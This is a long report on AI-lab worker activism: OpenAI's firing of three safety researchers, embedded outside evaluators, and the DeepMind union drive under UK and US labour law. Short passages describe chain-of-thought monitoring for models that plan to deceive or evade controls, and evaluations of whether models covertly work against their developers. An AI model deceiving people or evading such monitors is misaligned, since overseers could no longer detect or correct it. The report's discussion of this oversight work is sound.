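About two months after the July letter, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had coined the word "pacing", and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers replied that their jobs had required them to work with people outside OpenAI, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

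### What each side says happened

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

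OpenAI wrote on X the next morning that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

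OpenAI has not published its case against each person. Most of what is known comes from the researchers' own replies.

| Researcher | Conduct in dispute | The researcher's answer | Still unestablished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident | He was the technical contact for METR and tried to follow the policies as they then stood | What he told METR, and which rule OpenAI thinks he broke |
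| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened the email by accident and told the executive within minutes | Whether company records support this |
| Balesni | Sharing material with outsiders while working on commitments between AI companies | He checked in with his managers, discussed the work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details | What the material contained, and what his managers had approved |

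Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason in a meeting with its head of safety, but not in writing, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. When OpenAI explained the dismissals to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, it described a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations, but did not mention METR. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI objected to what Korbak sent METR, or how he sent it, rather than to the contact itself.

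Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported a more specific suspicion, that model designs had reached an outside expert through the encrypted messaging app Signal. The researchers deny wrongdoing and deny being the source of a September article in *The Information* about designs that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about a board-level memo they were rumoured to have shared.

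Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". That explanation fits Wang's case poorly, because opening an executive's email has no obvious connection with outside safety work. A leak of model designs does not explain her case either. OpenAI may have had different reasons for each dismissal, or the email may have been a pretext.

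Company records could settle much of this. They should contain Wang's request to IT, her message to the executive and Balesni's exchanges with his managers. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish them, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit, but it could let an independent reviewer read them.

### Why the work crossed company lines

The three researchers' case matters for collective action, even though they had not organised a protest, because they worked on a problem that one company's staff cannot solve alone.

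Current AI models write out much of their reasoning before they answer. Researchers and monitoring software can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning to deceive people or evade its controls. New designs or training methods could make the reasoning unreadable. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has called this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

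A developer that rejects a more powerful design to keep its models readable may fall behind a rival that adopts it. Balesni was therefore working on joint commitments among several companies. To negotiate one, researchers have to describe the designs they want to rule out, which can reveal what their own companies are considering. They later need to exchange enough evidence to check compliance. Confidentiality rules can forbid both steps, so strict enforcement of those rules may block a commitment even if the company's executives support the aim.

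Staff who sign an open letter do not usually have this problem, because they can state an opinion without revealing anything about a model. Employees need to exchange more confidential information as their joint demands become more technical.

### The employer's case for strict rules

OpenAI has strong reasons to control what its employees share. Even a short description of a model's design can help a competitor. Outside evaluators often work with several developers, as METR does with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so information can reach a rival by accident. The field is also small. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another evaluator, and Korbak used to work at Anthropic.

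The risk of spying is a second reason for a company not to excuse every disclosure made for the sake of safety, since a spy could offer the same excuse. A company worried about spies cannot rely on employees' accounts of their own motives, and it usually has no record of conversations on a private messaging app. Free Press Journal reported that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

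The company also needs to decide who speaks for it. An employee who talks to competitors about limits on future products could commit OpenAI to something its executives have not approved, or create an antitrust problem. As Joshua Achiam of OpenAI warned in 2024, product teams may also shut safety researchers out if they fear disclosure.

Employees have little legal protection here. California's SB 53 protects certain reports to officials and managers, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients.

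These arguments justify limits on what staff may share and which channels they may use, but staff still need to know where the limits are. The three researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", whereas the company maintains that the policies were "clear". If the researchers are right, they could have broken rules that OpenAI settled only after they had acted, but if OpenAI is right, they ignored a legitimate instruction and their good intentions do little to excuse it.

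### How unclear limits discourage people from speaking

A chilling effect occurs when fear of punishment leads people to avoid even things they are allowed to do. Suppose an employee is deciding whether to discuss a safety problem with an outside evaluator. Let v be what the conversation is worth to her, D what she would lose if OpenAI dismissed her, and q her estimate of the chance that it would. She goes ahead if

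v > qD

Suppose v is $20,000 and D is $4 million in pay and unvested shares (both figures are invented). She will talk only if she thinks the chance of dismissal is below 0.5%. If the three dismissals raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1%, her expected loss rises from $4,000 to $40,000 and she stays silent.

Even a strict rule keeps q close to zero for everything it permits, as long as the rule is clear. Unclear limits raise q for permitted conversations too, and they raise it for every remaining employee, though the company dismissed only three people. Most of the benefit of a warning goes to the public, so v may be small, and a slight increase in q may be enough to keep an employee from speaking up. The same fear can make each employee wait for more colleagues to join a protest before joining it.

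Since q is a belief, OpenAI could have caused this effect without meaning to, even if the three did break clear rules. They wrote that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" now leads to dismissal, everyone has to guess where the line is. Wang was harsher, writing that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

The evidence that staff have become more cautious is weak. It comes mainly from the three researchers, who had already left and want to show that their dismissals did harm. Forlini described a continuing debate inside OpenAI, so at least some employees were still willing to argue about the case.

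Wang urged her former colleagues to "take a stand now", but by early December there was no public sign of a petition, walkout or group resignation in support of the three. By contrast, about 2,700 Google employees signed a petition after Timnit Gebru's departure in 2020. The silence could mean that OpenAI staff were afraid, believed the company, or felt they knew too little to judge. The nearly unanimous 2023 letter is a poor comparison because senior managers signed it and every employee's shares were at stake.

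### The letter's three recommendations

Korbak and colleagues recommended that OpenAI:

1. keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and not use the dismissals as a reason to limit their access
2. preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and not go ahead with developments that would reduce it further
3. publicly support open discussion with outside safety researchers, and set out clearly how staff may work with them

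#### Outside auditors

On 12 September, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why such access matters. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

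On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. A month earlier, Anthropic had given METR staff access on broader terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
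| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment; no publication of results about internal-only models |
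| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's safety practices and incidents | Six people with employee-like access; no company veto over reports |

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic compared METR's six staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is, since bank examiners have legal powers and METR has only an agreement. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot stop METR from publishing a report. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker publication rights.

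OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can refuse their requests for further access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but he too thought the terms fell short of the pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

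In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the group's whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

The dismissals did not end OpenAI's work with METR, although the three researchers had feared they might. It is less clear whether the dismissals narrowed assessors' access. OpenAI was already planning some limits before the dismissals became public. Its principles for outside assessments, published on 22 September, included time for the company to fix problems before assessors published them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

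#### Readable reasoning

OpenAI has taken some steps to measure the problem. Apollo will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers, and Transluce can read some models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI also released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how predictable text is to a language model, so it can help show whether written reasoning is drifting from ordinary language. Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign". But none of these steps commits OpenAI to reject a design that would make its models harder to monitor.

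#### Clear rules for staff

The November agreements clarified the rules for employees' contact with Apollo. Apollo can speak freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Approved employees now have less reason to fear dismissal for talking to Apollo, but the rules do not cover the informal contact with other safety groups that the three researchers had wanted to protect.

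### Can outside assessors replace dissenting staff?

Outside assessors can do some of what dissenting employees have done. They do not lose unvested shares by criticising a developer, and people outside the company may find them easier to believe than a former employee with a grievance. Their reports can also reach the public quickly. According to NPR, a November report by METR on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation.

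But assessors need employees to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff "help you find your blind spots". She said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved. It added that the industry has no standards for such arrangements, and that OpenAI expects to deepen its own over time.

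The approval rule works worst for employees who may have the most important information. Someone who thinks a manager is hiding a problem has to let the company know about the conversation before explaining the problem to Apollo. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement on X, which Mowshowitz reproduces. This stops rumours from appearing as findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence against itself. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

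Assessors also have much less leverage than the researchers who build the models. If assessors walk out, OpenAI loses credibility, but its next model is not delayed. Meinke's complaint put pressure on OpenAI's reputation, and by 5 December the company's only public response had been a denial.

Assessors and willing employees therefore need each other. METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident from outside, but it relied on Korbak as its technical contact inside OpenAI. His successor has good reason to ask for written rules before answering METR's questions.

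## December 2026: Google DeepMind's London staff prepare to vote on a union

Some of Google DeepMind's employees in London want a union that Google would have to negotiate with by law. Union recognition means that an employer accepts, voluntarily or under an order, that a union bargains for a defined group of staff. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the DeepMind union would be the first at a leading AI laboratory anywhere in the world. Its supporters want to use it to end Google's military work, but British law doesn't require Google to bargain over that.

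### From the 2024 letter to the November application

In May 2024 about 200 employees, roughly 5% of Google DeepMind, signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations. *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts* quotes them as saying they were not concerned with "the geopolitics of any particular conflict". The contracts continued, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons. The union drive began with that decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a *WIRED* report.

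The organisers chose to be represented jointly by Unite, a large general union, and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology staff. In spring 2026 the CWU asked its members at DeepMind whether to seek recognition, and 98% supported it. Only people who had already joined the union took part, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across the office. *WIRED* gave no membership figures, so the 98% could be a few dozen people or several hundred.

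The unions' request for recognition became public on 5 May, a week after Google's classified contract with the Pentagon did. It covered about 1,000 staff tied to the London office, and management had 10 working days to accept it or agree to mediated talks. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, wrote that he hoped "recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary", according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

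Google refused on 20 May. A spokesperson said that the company had declined to recognise the unions voluntarily "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" but had offered to meet them through Acas, the public body that mediates in employment disputes (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). The CWU welcomed the offer.

The meetings produced no agreement. Chadfield complained that management had left the talks to human resources and labour-relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesman, Tom Hewett, said the company had listened to employees on both sides and had "acted in good faith from the outset". Human resources staff normally handle talks about pay and holidays, but they could hardly settle a dispute over a Pentagon contract.

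On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the government body that decides recognition disputes. The same day, the organisers emailed all UK staff, asking them to take part in a ballot and saying the organisers wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". The organisers expected the vote in the coming months. On 1 December *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the vote would happen soon but gave no date.

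At the start of November, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including the one at King's Cross in London (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The agreement followed a change in the law at the end of October that gave unions a right to communicate with workers who are not members, according to Telecompaper's *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect*. The agreement does not oblige Google to negotiate with Prospect.

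### What the staff want

The organisers have four demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries
- the return of Google's 2018 commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds

Ending military use would hurt Google by far the most, because the company would lose the contracts and the US government might punish it as it punished Anthropic. A right to refuse would hurt Google much less, since a manager could often give the work to someone else.

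The right to refuse work might also achieve less than its supporters hope. An engineer could decline to adapt Gemini for a targeting system, but someone who improves Gemini's general reasoning contributes to every use of the model, including military ones. To avoid that, the employee would have to refuse to work on Gemini at all. An independent ethics body could deal with this problem better if it had power over how Google deployed its models.

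One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff could regain leverage by taking part in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even through a seat on Alphabet's board. The organisers of Google's 2018 walkout asked for a board seat but did not get one.

### How a union wins recognition in Britain

The procedure comes from the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier for unions to win, and those changes took effect in April 2026, shortly before the DeepMind unions made their request.

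1. The union asks the employer to recognise it for a particular group of workers, called the bargaining unit. If the employer refuses or talks fail, the union can apply to the CAC.
2. The CAC checks that at least 10% of the proposed unit are union members. Ministers can lower this to as little as 2%. Until April 2026 the union also had to show that a majority would probably favour recognition.
3. The two sides try to agree on who belongs in the unit, and the CAC decides if they cannot.
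4. An independent person runs a secret ballot, which the union wins with a simple majority of the votes cast. If more than half of the unit are already union members, the CAC can order recognition without a ballot, although it may still call one.
5. After a win, the two sides agree on a procedure for bargaining, or the CAC imposes one. After a loss, the union must normally wait three years before applying again for the same unit.

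The unions at DeepMind would need about 100 members in a unit of 1,000 to pass the second step. The fourth step used to be much harder. A union had to win a majority of the votes, and its "yes" votes had to equal at least 40% of the whole unit, including people who did not vote. The table applies both rules to a unit of 1,200, the size that Steinhorn gives.

| Turnout | Votes cast | "Yes" votes needed before April 2026 | "Yes" votes needed now |
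|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 480, so the union could not win | 121 |
| 50% | 600 | 480 | 301 |
| 80% | 960 | 481 | 481 |

The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote. A victory on a 20% turnout would have the same legal force, but management would know that only about a tenth of the staff had voted for the union. It would then have little reason to fear a strike.

Unlike a petition, a secret ballot lets employees support the union without managers learning their names, while still producing an official count that management can trust. The two organisers who spoke to Steinhorn stayed anonymous and said they had taken ideas from a Serbian student movement that had no public leaders.

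The size of the unit may still cause trouble for the unions. Nolan counted around 1,000 staff tied to the London office, whereas *WIRED* described roughly 1,000 in "product-focused roles". A wider unit would include more people the unions have not tried to recruit, which could lower both the membership percentage and the share of "yes" votes.

A similar case shows how this stage can delay a vote. The CWU's technology branch is also seeking recognition for the UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. The branch and the staff's formal employer disagreed over managers' place in the bargaining unit. The CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). A dispute like this at DeepMind would probably push its ballot into 2027.

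Resignations could also hurt the campaign, because the employees most opposed to Google's military contracts may quit before they can vote. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who took part in the union drive, left in October over Google's military work. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, resigned the same month over similar concerns.

### Pay, hours and holidays

Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind's legal argument is that a union could negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies staff work on. The company is largely right about what the law compels. The 1992 Act defines compulsory bargaining as negotiations about pay, hours and holidays, so after a union victory Google could refuse to discuss the Pentagon and still meet its legal duty. Even on pay, it would have to negotiate but not agree.

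The law lets an employer and a union bargain over any subject they both accept, not only the three compulsory ones. The Act's definition of voluntary collective bargaining includes other conditions of employment, the allocation of work and discipline, and a right to refuse projects would fit naturally among these. But the unions would have to persuade Google to discuss it, and in May Google declined to recognise them even for the compulsory subjects.

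Recognition could help them do so. A union that negotiates pay can offer to accept a smaller rise in exchange for something else, such as an ethics body. Well-paid researchers who care more about military use than about their next pay rise might accept that trade. Google would have to give the union information it needs for pay bargaining and give union representatives paid time off for their duties. The representatives would meet management regularly, which Google's protesters have never been able to insist on.

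The organisers also hope that the British staff of OpenAI and Anthropic will follow their example. The three compulsory subjects would be the same at those companies, so employees there would face the same difficulty if they wanted to bargain over the release of a dangerous model.

### Would a research strike be lawful?

DeepMind staff in several countries have considered holding back their most valuable work in "research strikes". In Britain, even a union that the employer does not recognise can call a strike. But the 1992 Act protects the union and its organisers from being sued only if they act over a "trade dispute", meaning a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as conditions of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work.

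The closest precedent is *BBC v Hearn* (1977). A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, because its members opposed apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute and blocked the action. Lord Denning suggested that it might have become a trade dispute if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

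DeepMind's staff already demand something of that kind, the right to refuse projects. Two later rulings by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, suggest different answers on whether that would be enough for a trade dispute. In *Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers' Federation* (1982), Lord Cross said that a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by insisting that the employer write a suitable term into its contracts. In *P v NASUWT* (2003), however, the Lords accepted that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil were in a trade dispute, because they disagreed with their employer about what their jobs required.

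The unions' chances would therefore depend on the demand and on who went on strike.

| Demand | Must Google bargain over it? | Would a strike over it be a trade dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| End military use of Google's AI | No | Probably not: it concerns Google's customers |
| Restore the 2018 commitment | No | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Create an ethics body | No | Doubtful, unless it mainly decides what work staff must do |
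| Let staff refuse projects | No | Possibly, especially if Google has assigned the strikers military work |
| Raise pay | Yes | Yes |

A strike over pay would be the safest choice legally, but a judge could still find that the pay claim was a pretext for a protest about the Pentagon, and that the dispute was therefore not mainly about pay. The unions sent their request to Google UK. If another company in the group holds the Pentagon contract, Google could also argue that the staff are in dispute with the wrong company.

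A lawful research strike would also be impossible to keep secret. The union would have to win members' approval in a ballot for action short of a full strike, then give Google at least ten days' notice. It would not have to name the participants, but management would know why progress on Gemini had slowed. Employees who quietly held back their best ideas without a ballot would be harder to catch, but if Google caught them, they would usually lose the right to claim unfair dismissal.

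The strikers could lose their pay even if the action were lawful. In *British Telecommunications v Ticehurst* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that an employer need not accept partial work from a manager who refused to work normally during a dispute. Google could therefore tell participants to do their jobs fully or go home without pay. But they would have strong protection against dismissal for taking part in properly organised action, and the 12-week limit on this protection ended in February 2026.

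Liguori thinks the threat of a strike would be powerful. She told Steinhorn that systems like Gemini need constant maintenance and that companies "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think one was close. Employees also said that DeepMind had avoided layoffs for years because it worried about losing researchers. So L, the company's loss if staff stop working, is large. But the threat is much weaker if a court could block the strike within days, even if L is large.

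If a former DeepMind engineer wins his claim against Google, employees who object to military work will have some protection that doesn't depend on a union. He brought the claim after handing out leaflets in Google's London offices about the company's work for Israel and urging colleagues to unionise. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* reports that he accuses the company of discriminating against his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. British equality law protects some philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. He also argues that his leaflets and emails made him a whistleblower. Google concluded that he had resigned, which he denies, and DeepMind disputes his account.

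### How American law treats the same protests

Many of Google's AI researchers work in the United States, where the main labor law is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It protects most private-sector employees who take part in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), for example, the Supreme Court held that the Act protected seven workers who walked out of a freezing workshop. An employee who complains alone is usually not protected unless she is speaking for colleagues or trying to get them to act together.

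The Act does not cover independent contractors, supervisors or managers who help to set company policy. Some senior researchers may count as managers. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that a university's professors were managers because in practice they decided its academic policy. An AI company could make the same argument about scientists who choose what kind of model to train next. If staff won a real say over deployment, that argument would be stronger, and they might lose some of their legal protection.

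Protests about products and customers have weaker legal protection than protests about pay or safety at work. The Supreme Court ruled in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that workers may campaign on matters outside their own workplace, such as the minimum wage, but it added that some subjects have too little to do with employees' interests to be protected. In an earlier case, *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), television technicians in a dispute with their station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty.

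The wording of a protest therefore matters. A letter that says only that Gemini should not help choose bombing targets looks like criticism of a product. If the signers also ask Google not to assign them to such work, or to protect colleagues who refuse it, they have a better claim that the letter concerns their working conditions. Neither Google's 2018 Maven letter nor "We Will Not Be Divided" was mainly about working conditions.

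American staff who joined a research strike would risk much more than their colleagues in London. The National Labor Relations Board has long treated slowdowns as unprotected, reasoning that employees cannot stay at work, take their pay and choose which duties to perform.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed for a recognition ballot | Union membership of 10% | Signatures from 30% |
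| Votes needed to win | Majority of votes cast | Majority of votes cast |
| Compulsory subjects of bargaining | Pay, hours and holidays | Pay, hours and other conditions of employment |
| Research strike | Protected if it concerns a trade dispute and follows a ballot and notice | Unprotected: the employer may dismiss participants |
| Protest about a customer | No protection as industrial action unless it is mainly about the workers' own jobs | Protected only if it has a close enough link to their interests as employees |

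The US list of compulsory subjects is longer than the British one, but it does not normally include a company's choice of customers. American employees are also less likely to have a union to bargain for them. According to US government figures cited by Steinhorn, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one, compared with about 10% in other fields.

The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees formed in 2021, shows what staff can do without recognition. It is open to contractors and to employees across Alphabet, including Google DeepMind's American staff. It can run campaigns and support members who complain to the labour board. But Alphabet doesn't negotiate with it and has no duty to, because the union has never won a ballot covering Alphabet's own workforce.

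The union has done better for smaller groups of contractors and has negotiated agreements for some of them, but even a unanimous vote may not secure one. In 2023, contractors who worked on YouTube Music in Texas voted 41 to 0 to join. Google refused to bargain, saying that the staffing company Cognizant employed them, and the workers lost their jobs when the contract ended the following year. Highly specialised AI researchers would be much harder to replace, but US law would not give them a right to negotiate until their union was recognised.

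### DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

A non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's employment contracts unexpectedly helped the union drive. It barred many London staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. OpenAI had asked people to accept such terms when they left, but DeepMind staff signed theirs when they were hired, before they could know what they might want to criticise.

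Liguori brought the clause to public attention. She joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route power through electricity grids more efficiently. During maternity leave she learned more about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, and when she returned in August 2025 she wrote to her team about it. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that a senior manager refused to put Nimbus on the agenda of a team meeting. She then posted news articles on internal channels. She said that any containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language".

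She was also one of more than 600 employees who asked Google's chief executive not to sign the Pentagon contract. The day after the company announced the contract, she stopped work and used sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned on 20 October (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In a farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human".

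Liguori then spoke to the BBC despite the clause. "In principle I'm not allowed to criticize Google for the duration of my life," she said, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). She argued that stating facts was not criticism. She told Breese she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". A lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies could harm an employee far more than dismissal, and could come years after she had left.

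Her case led colleagues to check their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause. Some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the *Washington Post* that it was there "to basically intimidate people", even "if it's not enforceable" (Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Britain's whistleblower law overrides such a clause only for protected reports, and an objection to a lawful military contract may not qualify as one.

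Google gave way in part within about two weeks of Liguori's resignation, with different results for different groups:

- **New staff:** Google removed the part of its standard contract that extended the ban beyond the end of employment, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). They still cannot freely criticise the company while they work there.
- **Former staff:** A Google executive told UK employees that the company does not enforce the clause against people who have left. The clause itself stayed in their contracts.
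- **Current staff:** The same assurance will apply when they leave, but their contracts had not changed by 5 November, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported. By 1 December Google was looking to amend existing contracts as well, according to Steinhorn.

Liguori probably deserves much of the credit, since few people outside Google knew about the clause before she broke it. The staff discussion and the *Washington Post*'s report on 3 November added to the pressure. Google had little to lose by giving way. Suing a young mother for talking about Gaza would have done it far more harm than anything she said, and employees who found the clause in their own contracts had a new reason to vote for a union. Employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made management more cautious about opposing the union. Google did not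 change the military contracts that Liguori had resigned over.

Staff still want Google to delete the clause from contracts they have already signed. English courts can sometimes hold a company to a promise that people have relied on, but the company may be able to withdraw the promise for the future by giving reasonable notice. An employee who plans to criticise Google in five years therefore has good reason to want the change in writing.

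## What studies of worker protest show, and whether AI makes staff easier to replace

Supporters of the union at Google DeepMind told Steinhorn that they want to organise now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. Their hurry makes sense if staff won past disputes because they were scarce, and if AI is about to end that scarcity. Scholars have studied technology workers' protests since at least 2020, but they know much more about how staff protest than about how often staff win.

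### What researchers have counted

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed well-known examples from 2013 to 2019 of campaigns against autonomous weapons, efforts to make AI safe and ethical, and organising inside technology companies. He compared them with conditions that earlier scholars had linked to the success of expert groups and unions, and concluded that AI specialists had succeeded because they shared a strong culture and employers could not easily replace them. Their products also needed constant maintenance, and a company like Google, which depends on the public, was more vulnerable to bad publicity than one like Palantir, which depends on a few large clients.

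Belfield expected staff to lose power if the supply of specialists grew faster than demand, or if companies moved from research to more routine work. He also worried that a larger workforce would be less united. In a small British survey he cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (2022), Boag, Suresh and colleagues objected that Belfield had used only a handful of famous cases and had no convincing theory of why some campaigns fail. They used the archive of Collective Action in Tech, a project to document protests and build "a counter-power" to the industry. The archive holds records of 506 actions from 1969 to 2022, according to FASPE, an organisation that teaches professional ethics. The archive's founders searched a news database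 for articles in which words such as "petition" or "strike" appeared near words such as "employee", then added cases from organisers, reporters and the public.

Boag and colleagues sorted the entries tagged "ethics" using the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent action. They found that staff mostly chose methods that required little sacrifice. Of the 150 actions they identified, 73 were letters or petitions, 13 were assemblies and 11 were protest strikes.

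*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024), by two of the archive's builders, found 25 AI-related actions between 2010 and 2020, ten of them against particular contracts. Workers claimed a say in a system because it harmed them, they had helped to build it, or they understood it better than their managers did. Safety researchers usually rely on the last of these reasons. Protests based on technical understanding are older than modern AI. In 1986, fourteen AT&T employees and thirty outside computer scientists warned President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defence would contain too many errors to be safe.

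*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) covers protests at Google and Microsoft, including those by people who acted alone. Abdalla searched American newspapers and identified 153 actions from an initial 11,859 articles. These included 33 anonymous leaks, 33 quiet internal protests, such as petitions, and 25 lawsuits. The most common cause was working conditions, including pay and employment status, with 43 actions. War and Palestine together accounted for 22.

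The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s. Abdalla suggests that company crackdowns may have caused the later fall, but newspapers may also have become less interested in covering them. He also writes that successes have become rarer, although he collected data on the actions and their dates, not their results.

He also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in protests to rank 37 types of action by risk and impact. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean an exact match. The employees thought strikes and disruptive protests were the most effective and the riskiest forms of protest. They considered resignation risky but less effective than most other kinds of action. Only five people completed a full set of rankings, and these reflect their opinions rather than measured effects.

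Protests about a company's conduct can also lead to unions. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that when staff took part in social activism, labour activism at the same company became more likely six months to a year later. They argue that protest builds solidarity among participants and brings them into conflict with management. DeepMind fits this pattern, since its union drive began when Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons. But most technology companies with new unions have been much smaller than Google. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022), twelve unions formed in 2021, more than in any earlier year, mostly at smaller employers where organising was easier.

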